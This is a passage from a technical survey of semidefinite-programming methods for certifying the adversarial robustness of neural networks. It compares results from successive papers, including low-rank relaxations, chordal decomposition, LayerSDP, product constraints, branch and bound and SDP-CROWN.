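SDP-FO's clearest gain is on the convolutional MNIST network, where the linear program certifies almost no images. On the two 2018 networks with 500 hidden neurons, SDP-FO certified 85.2% and 80.2% of images, while PGD left 86.4% and 81.2% correctly classified, so only 1.2% and 1.0% of images remain undecided.

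Dathathri and colleagues also list results for an exact mixed-integer solver, including a verified accuracy of 34.4% for the first network in the table. This seems to be an error rate that they mistook for an accuracy, since the solver proved 65.6% of images robust in the experiments of Salman and colleagues. SDP-FO's 79.2% is still higher, but by 13.6 percentage points rather than 44.8.

The remaining gaps could come from the relaxation or from an unfinished search. To separate the two, Dathathri and colleagues solved ten small instances with both SDP-FO and a commercial interior-point solver. The interior-point bound was on average 0.80 away from the margin that PGD reached, and SDP-FO's bound was another 0.10 away. With the interval bounds of 2018, SDP-FO certified 83.0% of images on the adversarially trained network with 350 hidden neurons, close to the original 82%. So on small networks,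 the unfinished search explains little of the gap. The larger convolutional networks have no interior-point solution for comparison, and Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap to PGD widened as networks grew.

Larger radii also leave more inputs undecided. For a convolutional MNIST network trained and tested at a radius of 0.3, SDP-FO certified 43.4% of inputs, while 80.0% were still classified correctly under the PGD attack. Training has a large effect too. One small CIFAR-10 network, trained against attacks at twice the test radius, was so easy to certify that the linear program proved 38.9% of inputs robust, close to SDP-FO's 40.0%, but its clean accuracy was only 56.4%.

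SDP-FO took up to about 15 minutes per instance for fully connected networks and up to three hours for convolutional ones on one graphics processor, though it usually finished sooner. Five years later, Chiu and colleagues still described semidefinite methods as computationally prohibitive for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

### A matrix with few columns

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, kept the lifted matrix but stored it as a product

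$$P=VV^\top,$$

where $V$ has $n+1$ rows and only $r$ columns. Each row is one of the vectors from the geometric picture of the relaxation, written with $r$ coordinates. In the two-neuron example, the optimal matrix has rank two, and two columns describe it completely. The rows for $1,x_1,x_2,z_1,z_2$ are $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1.21,0.5)$ and $(1.21,-0.5)$. The product $VV^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, so that constraint disappears, and the number of unknowns drops from about $n^2/2$ to $nr$.

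Let $\phi_r$ be the smallest margin over all feasible matrices of rank at most $r$. Allowing more columns enlarges the feasible set, so

$$m_j=\phi_1\ \ge\ \phi_2\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ \phi_{n+1},$$

where $m_j$ is the true worst-case margin and $\phi_{n+1}$ is the value of the ordinary semidefinite relaxation. The disadvantage is that the constraints are now quadratic in $V$ and the problem is nonconvex. A local solver may stop at a point whose margin is above $\phi_r$, and such a margin proves nothing.

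The proof comes from the multipliers that the local solver returns along with its solution. Chiu and Zhang set any negative multipliers on inequalities to zero and form the dual matrix $S$. If $\beta$ is the multiplier on the constraint $P[1]=1$, and $R^2$ is an upper limit on the sum of the squares of all variables including the constant 1, then

$$m_j\ \ge\ \beta+R^2\min\{0,\lambda_{\min}(S)\}.$$

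This is the correction from the two-neuron example, where $R^2$ was 11. It holds for any multipliers, however poor the local solution is.

The rank limit has no multiplier, so the dual problem is the same for every $r$. By weak duality, no bound of this form can exceed $\phi_{n+1}$. Chiu and Zhang describe their relaxation as at least as tight as the semidefinite one. This is true of $\phi_r$, but the margin they can certify is never better than that of the full semidefinite program with the same constraints, so the gain is only computational.

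If $S$ has a clearly negative eigenvalue, the corresponding eigenvector gives a direction for improving the solution. The algorithm appends a column to $V$, moves the new column along the eigenvector and restarts the local solver. Chiu and Zhang prove that this direction lowers the objective, provided that no neuron's input vector is exactly at the kink of the ReLU. In their experiments, ten columns were always enough to reduce the gap between the local solution and its certificate to about $10^{-8}$. A guarantee for every case may require on the order of $\sqrt n$ columns, which would remove much of the computational saving.

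### Results under $\ell_2$ attack

Chiu and Zhang tested three of the MNIST networks from the study of the convex relaxation barrier, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the number of images certified out of the first 1,000 that each network classified correctly. The "best LP" comes from the same study, adapted to the $\ell_2$ norm. The low-rank method with bounds uses that LP's intervals for the hidden neurons.

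| Training and $\ell_2$ radius | No attack found by PGD | Low-rank, with bounds | Low-rank, without bounds | α,β-CROWN | Best LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 757 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 392 | 248 | 11 |
| Against the LP bound, 1.0 | 755 | 730 | 708 | 641 | 411 |
| Against the LP bound, 1.5 | 505 | 391 | 350 | 316 | 23 |
| Ordinary, 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 866 | 797 | 728 |
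| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 187 | 124 | 37 |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, 12 of the 1,000 images remain undecided. The version with bounds took 38 to 218 seconds per image on a laptop, and the version without them took 20 to 30 seconds. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds, and its average time ranged from 10 to 253 seconds.

The $\ell_2$ norm favours the semidefinite method in this comparison because bound propagation replaces the ball with a much larger box. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the low-rank method still certified more images than every LP-based verifier tested when it used bounds. Without bounds, it did no better than the best LP on the network trained against the LP bound.

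Bounds on individual neurons matter more in deeper networks. Chiu and Zhang also adversarially trained networks with four, six and nine hidden layers. With these bounds, their relaxation was clearly tighter than the best LP at all three depths, but without them it became loose at six layers and was looser than the best LP at nine.

### Strict feasibility and why depth threatens it

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), identifies a second obstacle for interior-point solvers, besides the computation they require. A semidefinite program is strictly feasible if some matrix satisfies all its constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. An interior-point method moves through such matrices, so it becomes numerically unstable if none exist or if they all have an eigenvalue extremely close to zero.

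The two-neuron example at the clean input $(-1,0)$ shows how strict feasibility can fail. By interval arithmetic, both activations are zero throughout the ball with $\epsilon=0.1$. The constraints then force the diagonal entries of $P$ that represent their squares to be zero, so $P$ has a zero eigenvalue and cannot be positive definite, as strict feasibility requires. Deleting the two neurons removes this cause of failure.

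Ueda and colleagues point out that losing strict feasibility can also make the primal and dual optima differ. They prove that the feasible set of this program is bounded, so its two optima must be equal. However, it may be that no finite multipliers attain the optimum, in which case the multipliers grow without limit as a solver approaches it.

To measure the effect, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can take. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and arithmetic with 512 bits of precision. On MNIST, the average of this value fell from $2\times10^{-5}$ with two hidden layers to $4\times10^{-9}$ with eight, and was numerically zero from ten layers on. The solver finished 98% of instances with up to eight layers, 18% with ten and none with 16.

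The theory explains this only partly. The zero-diagonal argument applies if some neuron in the program has an upper bound of zero, but Ueda and colleagues remove all such neurons beforehand. They also prove that a neuron with very small weights and bias forces a small eigenvalue, but their limit on the eigenvalue grows from layer to layer unless the weights are small, so it does not predict the decline with depth.

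Narrow bounds on the activations provide another mechanism. If an activation $z$ has bounds $l$ and $u$, its constraint implies

$$P[z^2]-(l+u)P[z]+\tfrac14(l+u)^2\ \le\ \tfrac14(u-l)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is $v^\top Pv$ for a vector $v$ of length at least 1, so the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ is at most $\tfrac14(u-l)^2$. If an activation is confined to an interval of width 0.001, this eigenvalue is at most $2.5\times10^{-7}$. This effect depends on the units, and SDP-FO removes it by shifting and rescaling to $[-1,1]$.

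### Five remedies and the dispute over neuron bounds

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes on networks with 20 neurons per layer and full-size MNIST images. Three loosen the program by dropping the bounds on hidden activations, allowing an error of 0.01 in each ReLU equation, or widening the ReLU constraint for negative inputs with a "leaky" ReLU, which has a small slope there. The other two only rescale the matrix or the weights. The table gives the share of instances in which the solver reduced the primal-dual gap below $10^{-6}$.

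| Hidden layers | 2018 program | No hidden bounds | ReLU tolerance | Leaky ReLU | Matrix rescaled | Weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dropping the hidden bounds worked best and solved 88% of the instances on which the 2018 program had failed. It does not seem to work by restoring the interior. In the high-precision tests on small images, the smallest eigenvalue without hidden bounds was still about $10^{-8}$ at eight layers and numerically zero at twelve, yet the solver finished every full-size instance at that depth. Something other than the missing interior must contribute to the failures.

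Ueda and colleagues conclude that the bounds harm feasibility and bring no benefit, and that earlier work included them without solid reasons. The table supports the claim about feasibility, but most of the other evidence conflicts with the claim that the bounds bring no benefit. Without hidden bounds, the certificates of Raghunathan and colleagues were vacuous on their network with three hidden layers. In Chiu and Zhang's tests, the bounds raised the number of certified images for the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.7 from 187 to 381, and at nine layers the relaxation beat the best linear program only with the bounds.

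The difference probably comes from what Ueda and colleagues measured. They compared optimal values only on instances where every method converged. This excluded almost all networks with ten or more layers, where the bounds should matter most. Their networks were also very narrow, and they did not report how many images each version certified. Dropping the bounds makes the program easier to solve, but on a wide or deep network the solution may be too loose to prove robustness.

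A semidefinite program whose feasible set has no interior can still give a useful certificate. Ueda and colleagues checked one instance on each of four networks from earlier studies, with between two and nine hidden layers, and found smallest eigenvalues at or near zero in all of them. One of the four was the adversarially trained network on which Chiu and Zhang had certified 762 of 774 candidate images with the bounds in place.

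## 2020 to 2026: Extra constraints, smaller matrices and branching

SDP-FO and the low-rank method solve the 2018 program faster, but neither can prove more than that program allows. Other researchers changed the program itself, adding constraints to tighten it and splitting its matrix into smaller ones to reduce computation.

### Chordal decomposition

The lifted matrix $P$ of a deep network contains every product of two variables, but the constraints use only a few of them. Each ReLU equation multiplies a neuron's output by outputs of the layer before it, and each bound involves a square. A product that links the input to the second hidden layer appears in no constraint except $P\succeq0$. Chordal decomposition leaves such products out. It replaces $P$ with one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers,

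$$P_i\ \text{ in place of }\ \begin{pmatrix}1\\x^i\\x^{i+1}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\x^i\\x^{i+1}\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top},\qquad i=0,\dots,L-1 .$$

Each $P_i$ must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must agree on all the entries they share.

The vector picture of the relaxation shows why this loses nothing. The entries of each $P_i$ are the dot products of a set of vectors. The sets for $P_0$ and $P_1$ both include vectors for the constant 1 and for the first hidden layer. Because the two matrices agree on the entries they share, these vectors have the same lengths and angles in both sets, so one can rotate the second set until the shared vectors coincide. The dot products of all the vectors then form one larger positive semidefinite matrix, including the entries missing from $P_0$ and $P_1$. Repeating this step layer by layer rebuilds the whole of $P$.

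The argument depends on the links between layers forming a chain, which is how Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) describe a network in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*. It fails for a ring. For example, suppose four unit vectors are linked in a ring, where the first three links require neighbours to be equal and the fourth requires them to be opposite. Each link can be satisfied by itself, but no four vectors satisfy all of them. The general condition is that the graph of links is chordal, which means that every ring of four or more nodes has a link between two nodes that are not neighbours in the ring. For other graphs, the usual remedy, described in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), is to add links until the graph becomes chordal, which makes the blocks larger.

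DeepSDP works with multipliers, so there the decomposition applies to its matrix inequality. If the entries for non-neighbouring layers are zero, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that are each confined to one block. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

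Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, used this to replace DeepSDP's large inequality with an equivalent collection of smaller ones. A pair constraint between neurons in distant layers would put nonzero entries outside the layer-by-layer blocks, so including it requires larger blocks. This is a drawback because these constraints had tightened DeepSDP the most.

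How much splitting reduces the matrix size depends on the shape of the network. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2018 has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. Its matrix of 1,135 rows splits into blocks of 985, 301 and 151 rows, so the largest block is almost as big as the original. With eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, a matrix of 1,585 rows splits into one block of 885 rows and seven of 201, which together have fewer than half as many entries. But the entries that blocks share must be equal, and there are 5,150 of them for each of seven shared layers. This adds about 36,000 equations to a program that had about 4,000 constraints. An interior-point solver slows down as the number of constraints grows, so merging some of the blocks again can be faster.

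### LayerSDP

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) combined the decomposition with the upper side of the triangle relaxation. The 2018 program lacks this constraint, so it can be looser than the triangle relaxation even for a single ReLU. The new program, LayerSDP, includes the constraints of both relaxations, so its bound is at least as tight as the bound from either one.

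The extra constraint matters in practice. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ordinary training, the 2018 program certified fewer images than the linear program at radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer. LayerSDP certified more images than the 2018 program and was about 100 times faster.

The triangle also forces the output of every stably inactive neuron to zero, so Batten and colleagues delete these neurons without changing the optimum. They also tried FastSDP, a version that takes less computation, in which neighbouring blocks agree only on the values of the shared neurons, not their products. In the vector picture, the vectors for the shared neurons have the same components along $\vec e$ in both blocks, but their lengths and the angles between them may differ, so the blocks no longer fit together into one matrix. FastSDP's bound lies between those of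 the linear program and LayerSDP.

The table shows results for the first 100 MNIST test images, with seconds per image in brackets. A network labelled 6×100 has five hidden layers of 100 neurons, because the 6 includes the output layer. The times for the 2018 program are averages over three images.

| Network and $\ell_\infty$ radius | No attack found by PGD | LP | FastSDP | LayerSDP | 2018 program |
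|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, adversarial, 0.1 | 94% | 65% | 72% (81) | 91% (160) | 82% (3,974) |
| 2018, trained on the LP bound, 0.1 | 80% | 79% | same as LayerSDP | 80% (12) | 80% (2,453) |
| 2018, trained on the gradient bound, 0.1 | 84% | 35% | same as LayerSDP | 84% (3,392) | 80% (17,726) |
| 6×100, 0.026 | 91% | 21% | 24% (31) | 75% (545) | – (2,456) |
| 9×100, 0.026 | 86% | 18% | 18% (39) | 35% (470) | – (2,386) |
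| 6×200, 0.015 | 96% | 30% | 33% (89) | 92% (2,133) | – (16,030) |
| 9×200, 0.015 | 91% | 27% | 27% (131) | 42% (1,874) | – (19,698) |

On the networks with five hidden layers, LayerSDP certifies about three times as many images as the linear program. FastSDP barely improves on the linear program on any of the four deep networks, so most of the semidefinite program's advantage on these networks depends on the agreement between products. With eight hidden layers, LayerSDP leaves about half of the images undecided. In published results, the tighter single-neuron linear relaxation from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* certified 38.4% of images on 9×100 and 52.8% on 9×200, slightly more than LayerSDP.

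The rise from 82% to 91% on the first network comes mostly from tighter neuron bounds, not from the triangle constraints. Batten and colleagues computed the bounds with symbolic interval propagation instead of the interval arithmetic used in 2018. With interval arithmetic, LayerSDP certifies only 80% of the same images. SDP-FO had also reached 91% on this network with tighter bounds and no triangle constraints.

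### Products of valid inequalities

Multiplying two non-negative quantities gives another non-negative quantity. If a neuron's output satisfies $z\le u$ and a variable $x$ in the previous layer satisfies $x\ge l$, then $(u-z)(x-l)\ge0$. In the lifted matrix this becomes the linear constraint

$$P[zx]\ \le\ u\,P[x]+l\,P[z]-ul .$$

Like DeepSDP's pair constraint, the product matters only in the relaxation, where $P[zx]$ is a separate unknown. Optimisation researchers call this use of products the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT). *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) added such products to LayerSDP.

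They first looked for products that the program already implies. They discarded, among others, the products of $z_i-a_i\ge0$ and $z_j-a_j\ge0$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the inputs of two ReLUs, arguing that $P\succeq0$ implies them. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, had already concluded that product constraints in general only add computation. Their proof covers the case $i=j$, where the product is a square and a positive semidefinite matrix does make it non-negative. The conclusion is wrong for two different neurons, as the two-neuron example shows.

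There $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with both inputs between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The product of $z_1-x_1-x_2\ge0$ and $z_2-x_1+x_2\ge0$ is

$$z_1z_2-z_1x_1+z_1x_2-z_2x_1-z_2x_2+x_1^2-x_2^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

For $\epsilon=1$, the optimal matrix of the 2018 program is positive semidefinite but gives $-0.21$ here, so Brown and colleagues' relaxation excludes it.

Adding this one constraint lowers the bound on $z_1+z_2$ from $2.414\epsilon$ to $2.309\epsilon$. With $s=z_1+z_2$ and $t=z_1-z_2$, the proof is the identity

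$$4x_1^2+\tfrac43x_2^2-s^2=\big[(s-2x_1)^2-(t-2x_2)^2\big]-2\big[s^2+t^2-2x_1s-2x_2t\big]+3\big(t-\tfrac43x_2\big)^2 .$$

The first bracket is four times the product above, so it is non-negative. The second bracket is zero by the two ReLU equations, and the last term is a square. Hence $s^2\le4x_1^2+\tfrac43x_2^2\le\tfrac{16}3\epsilon^2$, and $s\le\tfrac4{\sqrt3}\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.1$, a correct class with a constant score of 0.24 now gets a certificate, which it could not get from the 2018 program. The products that Lan and colleagues kept do not exclude the old optimal matrix, so in this small example the bound stays at $2.414\epsilon$ with those products.

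On deeper networks, those products help a great deal. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons allow up to 30,000 products of bounds between them, too many to include routinely, so Lan and colleagues rank them by the size of the weight connecting the two neurons. In their example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1-x_2+0.1)$ with inputs between 0 and 1, the products with $x_2$ alone constrain the output almost as tightly as the products with both inputs. Their algorithm adds the top 10% of products for each neuron, solves the program and increases the share to 20% if the bound is still negative. On random networks with up to ten hidden layers, the first 20% brought most of the improvement.

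They tested the method on the first 100 MNIST test images with two kinds of neuron bounds. The results for β-CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, come from earlier work.

| Share certified | LayerSDP, interval arithmetic | With products, interval arithmetic | LayerSDP, symbolic bounds | With products, symbolic bounds | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, adversarial | 80% | 88% | 91% | 94% | – |
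| 6×100 | 60% | 82% | 75% | 90% | 69.9% |
| 9×100 | 22% | 56% | 35% | 70% | 62.0% |

The products and the neuron bounds both matter. On 9×100, products raise the share by 34 or 35 percentage points, and better bounds raise it by 13 or 14. The method beats β-CROWN there only with the better bounds. (The paper lists radii of 0.026 and 0.015 for the last two networks, although the LayerSDP figures it quotes for both belong to 0.026.)

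With products, an image took about 55 minutes on 6×100 and three hours on 9×100, as estimated from five images. LayerSDP alone took about two hours on 9×100 in these tests, compared with under eight minutes in those of Batten and colleagues. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to two steps they left out: merging blocks to balance their size against the number of equations, and converting the program efficiently into the solver's format. Such choices can change the running time by a factor of about 15, which makes times from different papers hard to compare.

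Lan and colleagues also certified two networks with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, which earlier semidefinite methods could not handle. They report certifying 82% of images at a radius of 0.1 and 26% at 0.3, where the linear program certified none. But both networks had been trained for certification with interval bounds, and published results for plain interval arithmetic are 80% and 22%. The semidefinite program therefore added only a few percentage points to interval arithmetic, which takes very little computation, and it needed about 98 and 13 minutes per image.

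### Nonconvex cuts

Ma and Sojoudi worked on the missing rank condition directly. Write $v$ for the vector of all inputs and activations, $\bar v$ for its values in the first column of $P$, and $V$ for the block of $P$ that contains the products. The relaxation requires $V-\bar v\bar v^\top$ to be positive semidefinite, while for a real input this difference is zero. In any direction $\phi$, the quantity

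$$\phi^\top V\phi-(\phi^\top\bar v)^2$$

is therefore zero for a real input and can be positive in the relaxation. If $P$ is an average of several runs of the network, this is the variance of $\phi^\top v$ over those runs. Requiring it to be at most zero would restore what the relaxation lost, but that constraint is not convex.

Ma and Sojoudi approximate it in pieces. Two additional semidefinite programs find the range of $\phi^\top\bar v$, and they divide this range into equal intervals. If $\phi^\top v$ lies between $\xi$ and $\xi'$, then

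$$\phi^\top V\phi\ \le\ (\xi+\xi')\,\phi^\top\bar v-\xi\xi' ,$$

which is the familiar box constraint for the combination $\phi^\top v$. It limits the variance to a quarter of the squared length of the interval, so ten times as many intervals reduce the limit by a factor of 100.

A real input satisfies the constraint for at least one interval, but which one depends on the input. In the two-neuron example with $\epsilon=1$, the optimal matrix sets $x_2$ to 0 and its square to 1. Dividing the range of $x_2$ at zero gives the alternatives $x_2^2\le-x_2$ and $x_2^2\le x_2$, and the matrix violates both. But the points $x_2=1$ and $x_2=-1$ each satisfy one of them, and averaging their values of $x_2$ and $x_2^2$ gives 0 and 1 again, so no valid linear inequality in $x_2$ and $x_2^2$ alone can exclude the matrix. Ma and Sojoudi use a linear program that includes the network's other linear constraints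 to search for an inequality that holds in every piece and fails at the current solution. If they find one, they add it, solve the semidefinite program again and choose new directions from the eigenvectors of $V-\bar v\bar v^\top$.

They tested up to ten rounds on small networks for the Iris dataset, which classifies flowers by a few measurements:

| Hidden layers | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Division points | 2018 program | With nonconvex cuts |
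|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 0.075 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.075 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the percentages are all multiples of 20 and the plots show five inputs per network, so the samples were probably tiny. With ten hidden layers, each input took 143 to 166 seconds, and the linear programs that search for cuts took more than half of that time. Those programs have a variable for every entry of the lifted matrix, so the MNIST networks of 2018 would require hundreds of thousands of variables.

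Ma and Sojoudi also state that the gap shrinks to zero with unlimited rounds and division points. Their main theorem shows that the bound never gets worse and, under certain conditions, strictly improves in each round. That alone doesn't guarantee that the bound converges to the exact value, since the improvements can become so small that it levels off before getting there.

In *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023) also add a nonlinear constraint to the relaxation. To handle it, they solve a sequence of convex programs in the layer-based form, which avoids the single large matrix. They prove that this gives a tighter result than earlier semidefinite programs.

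### Splitting an instance into cases

A verifier can solve a separate program for each piece and keep the worst bound, instead of combining the pieces into one inequality. The pieces cover the ball, so this bound is still proven for the whole ball. Branch and bound repeats this process, splitting only the pieces whose bound is still negative.

*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) studies how to choose the splits for both kinds of relaxation. A split can divide the set of inputs, or it can treat the active and inactive states of an unstable neuron separately, which makes that neuron linear in each case. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the two options are the same, because the neuron changes state along a plane in the input space.

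The choice of split matters even for two neurons:

| Split in the two-neuron example | LP bound on $z_1+z_2$ | SDP bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3\epsilon$ | $2.41\epsilon$ |
| State of the second neuron | $3\epsilon$ | $2.31\epsilon$ |
| States of both neurons | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ |

Fixing the second neuron's state doesn't improve the linear program's bound. In the active case, $x=(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$ is still feasible, with $z_2$ at its true value of $2\epsilon$, and the triangle relaxation still allows $z_1=\epsilon$ when its true value is 0. Halving the input box at $x_2=0$ instead would lower the bound to $2.67\epsilon$ in each half. The neuron split does improve the semidefinite program's bound, because that program still links the first neuron to the inputs that the second one uses. Once both neurons' states are fixed, the problem is convex and both bounds are exact.

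In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023) embedded a semidefinite program in a branch-and-bound search. They first tightened the program with linear constraints based on eigenvectors, then proved that branching can close the remaining gap completely. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron the search splits. If each program takes several minutes, even ten levels of splitting could take days for a single image. A semidefinite branching search is therefore practical only if its tighter bounds settle most instances after very few splits.

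### One program for all rival classes

All the programs so far handle one rival class at a time, so an image from a dataset with 100 classes needs 99 of them. Boyer and colleagues put all the rivals into a single program. For each rival $j$ they introduce a selector $\beta_j$, which is 1 if the program compares the correct class with $j$ and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

$$\min_{x,\beta}\ f_y(x)-\sum_{j\ne y}\beta_jf_j(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j\ne y}\beta_j=1,\quad \beta_j\in\{0,1\} .$$

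The minimum equals the lowest of the separate worst-case margins, which is the margin over the rival class that comes closest to overtaking the correct one. If it is positive, the network is robust against every rival class.

The relaxation lifts the selectors along with the neurons. The objective multiplies selectors by neurons in the last hidden layer, so only the last block of the chordal decomposition grows. The condition that $\beta_j$ is 0 or 1 becomes $\beta_j^2=\beta_j$, and the product of any two different selectors must be zero. Multiplying the bounds on the selectors by the bounds on the neurons and scores gives further constraints. Boyer and colleagues also remove a rival beforehand if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another rival.

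In the relaxation, the selectors can take fractional values and mix several rivals. With otherwise identical constraints, the combined bound is never tighter than the weakest of the separate bounds, because the optimal matrix for the rival with the weakest bound, with that rival's selector set to 1, satisfies the combined program and has the same objective value. The method can therefore certify more images only by using the time it saves to add more product constraints.

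### Removing stably active neurons

A stably active neuron passes its weighted sum on unchanged, so one can substitute this sum wherever the neuron appears and drop the neuron from the matrix. This would be simple with one large matrix, but it causes a problem in the layered form. If a neuron $z$ in the second hidden layer receives input from a stably active neuron in the first, the substitution introduces products of $z$ with the network's inputs into the equation $z(z-a)=0$, and no block contains those products.

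Boyer and colleagues replace each missing product with linear bounds. If $0\le z\le u$ and $l\le x\le v$, then

$$\max(lz,\ vz+ux-uv)\ \le\ zx\ \le\ \min(vz,\ lz+ux-ul) .$$

These are the same product constraints as before, but here they replace the product itself. The ReLU equation becomes a set of inequalities, so this pruning can loosen the bound, unlike deleting inactive neurons. The paper swaps the upper and lower bounds. With $z=x=0.5$ and both intervals equal to $[0,1]$, its lower bound would be 0.5, although the product is 0.25. This is probably a misprint, but a program that used the printed inequalities could exclude real inputs and return invalid certificates. The code is public, so others can check which version it uses.

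Pruning cut the computation for the one-rival program with product constraints by more than half. For the combined program, it cut computation by more than 60% when stably active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than 1.5 to 1. The loss in the bound also shrank as the share of stable neurons grew. These measurements come from the 9×100 network, and those for the combined program cover only ten images.

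### Results with ten and a hundred classes

The main comparison covers two MNIST architectures and one network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues retrained all three networks with PGD attacks, so their results are not directly comparable with earlier results for networks of the same name. Each cell gives the number of certified images out of those classified correctly and the average time per image in seconds.

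| Network and $\ell_\infty$ radius | All rivals in one program | One rival at a time, 10% of products | One rival at a time, no products | 2018 program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100, 0.026 | 25/96 (5,896) | 41/96 (3,699) | 41/96 (559) | – (6,717, from 30 images) |
| 9×200, 0.015 | 71/100 (5,054) | 56/100 (12,184) | 56/100 (906) | – (48,817, from 30 images) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121/139 (2,091) | – (92,776, from one image) | – (72,136, from one image) | solver failed |

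On 9×100, even with all the product constraints, the new method certifies 16 fewer images than the layered program without products and takes over ten times as long. The fractional selectors and the pruning of active neurons evidently loosen the relaxation more than the products tighten it here. Boyer and colleagues likewise found that pruning reduced the number of certificates on this network. On 9×200, the new method certifies 15 more images with 60% of the products, but still takes more than five times as long as the program without products. In the one-rival programs, including 10% of the products certified no additional images on either network, whereas Lan and colleagues had reported large gains.

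The speed advantage appears with 100 classes, where the combined program takes about 35 minutes per image and the layered one-rival program took 20 hours on the one image tested. The one-rival method solves a separate program for each rival, which implies that its time grows linearly with the number of classes, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. Ten classes require nine programs, and 100 require 99. At 20 hours for 99 programs, each took about 12 minutes, so the combined program takes about as long as three of them.

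A separate test supports the claim that the new method's running time hardly depends on the number of classes. Boyer and colleagues merged three datasets of characters and clothing and trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of the classes. As the number of classes grew, the running time of the one-rival programs rose steeply, while that of the combined program stayed roughly constant. They used only one image per class.

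The CIFAR-100 result of 121 out of 139 overstates the network's useful robustness. The network classified only 139 of the 1,000 selected images correctly, so its certified accuracy on the sample is 12.1%. The radius is also extremely small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring values in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, so a ball of radius 0.001 around such an image contains no other 8-bit image. The MNIST result is also limited, because its 100 images come from the training set.

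Boyer and colleagues propose using their program inside branch and bound. Each split makes more neurons stable, so pruning would shrink the program as the search goes deeper. A single search could also cover all the rival classes.

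## 2025 and 2026: Semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Branch and bound with semidefinite programs is slow because a single case can take minutes. Verifiers based on bound propagation are fast enough to work through millions of cases, but their bounds are very loose for the $\ell_2$ ball, where semidefinite bounds are often tight. SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, extends bound propagation with a formula derived from a small semidefinite program, so the verifier never has to solve one.

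### How CROWN computes a bound

CROWN looks for a linear function of the input that stays below the margin everywhere in the ball. It starts at the output, where the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and works backwards. Suppose that the input $a$ of an unstable ReLU lies in $[l,u]$. Then

$$\alpha a\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a)\ \le\ \frac{u(a-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

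CROWN replaces each neuron with the lower bound if the neuron's coefficient in the margin is positive, and with the upper bound if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the layer's weighted sums, and therefore of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this step for every layer gives a bound $g^\top x+h$ in terms of the network's input $x$. Its minimum over the ball is $g^\top\bar x+h-\epsilon\|g\|_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $g^\top\bar x+h-\epsilon\|g\|_2$ for $\ell_2$.

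The same procedure computes the intervals $[l,u]$, bounding each neuron's weighted sum instead of the margin. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a version called α-CROWN adjusts $\alpha$ by gradient ascent to tighten the bound and can stop at any time. A graphics processor can run many of these passes in parallel.

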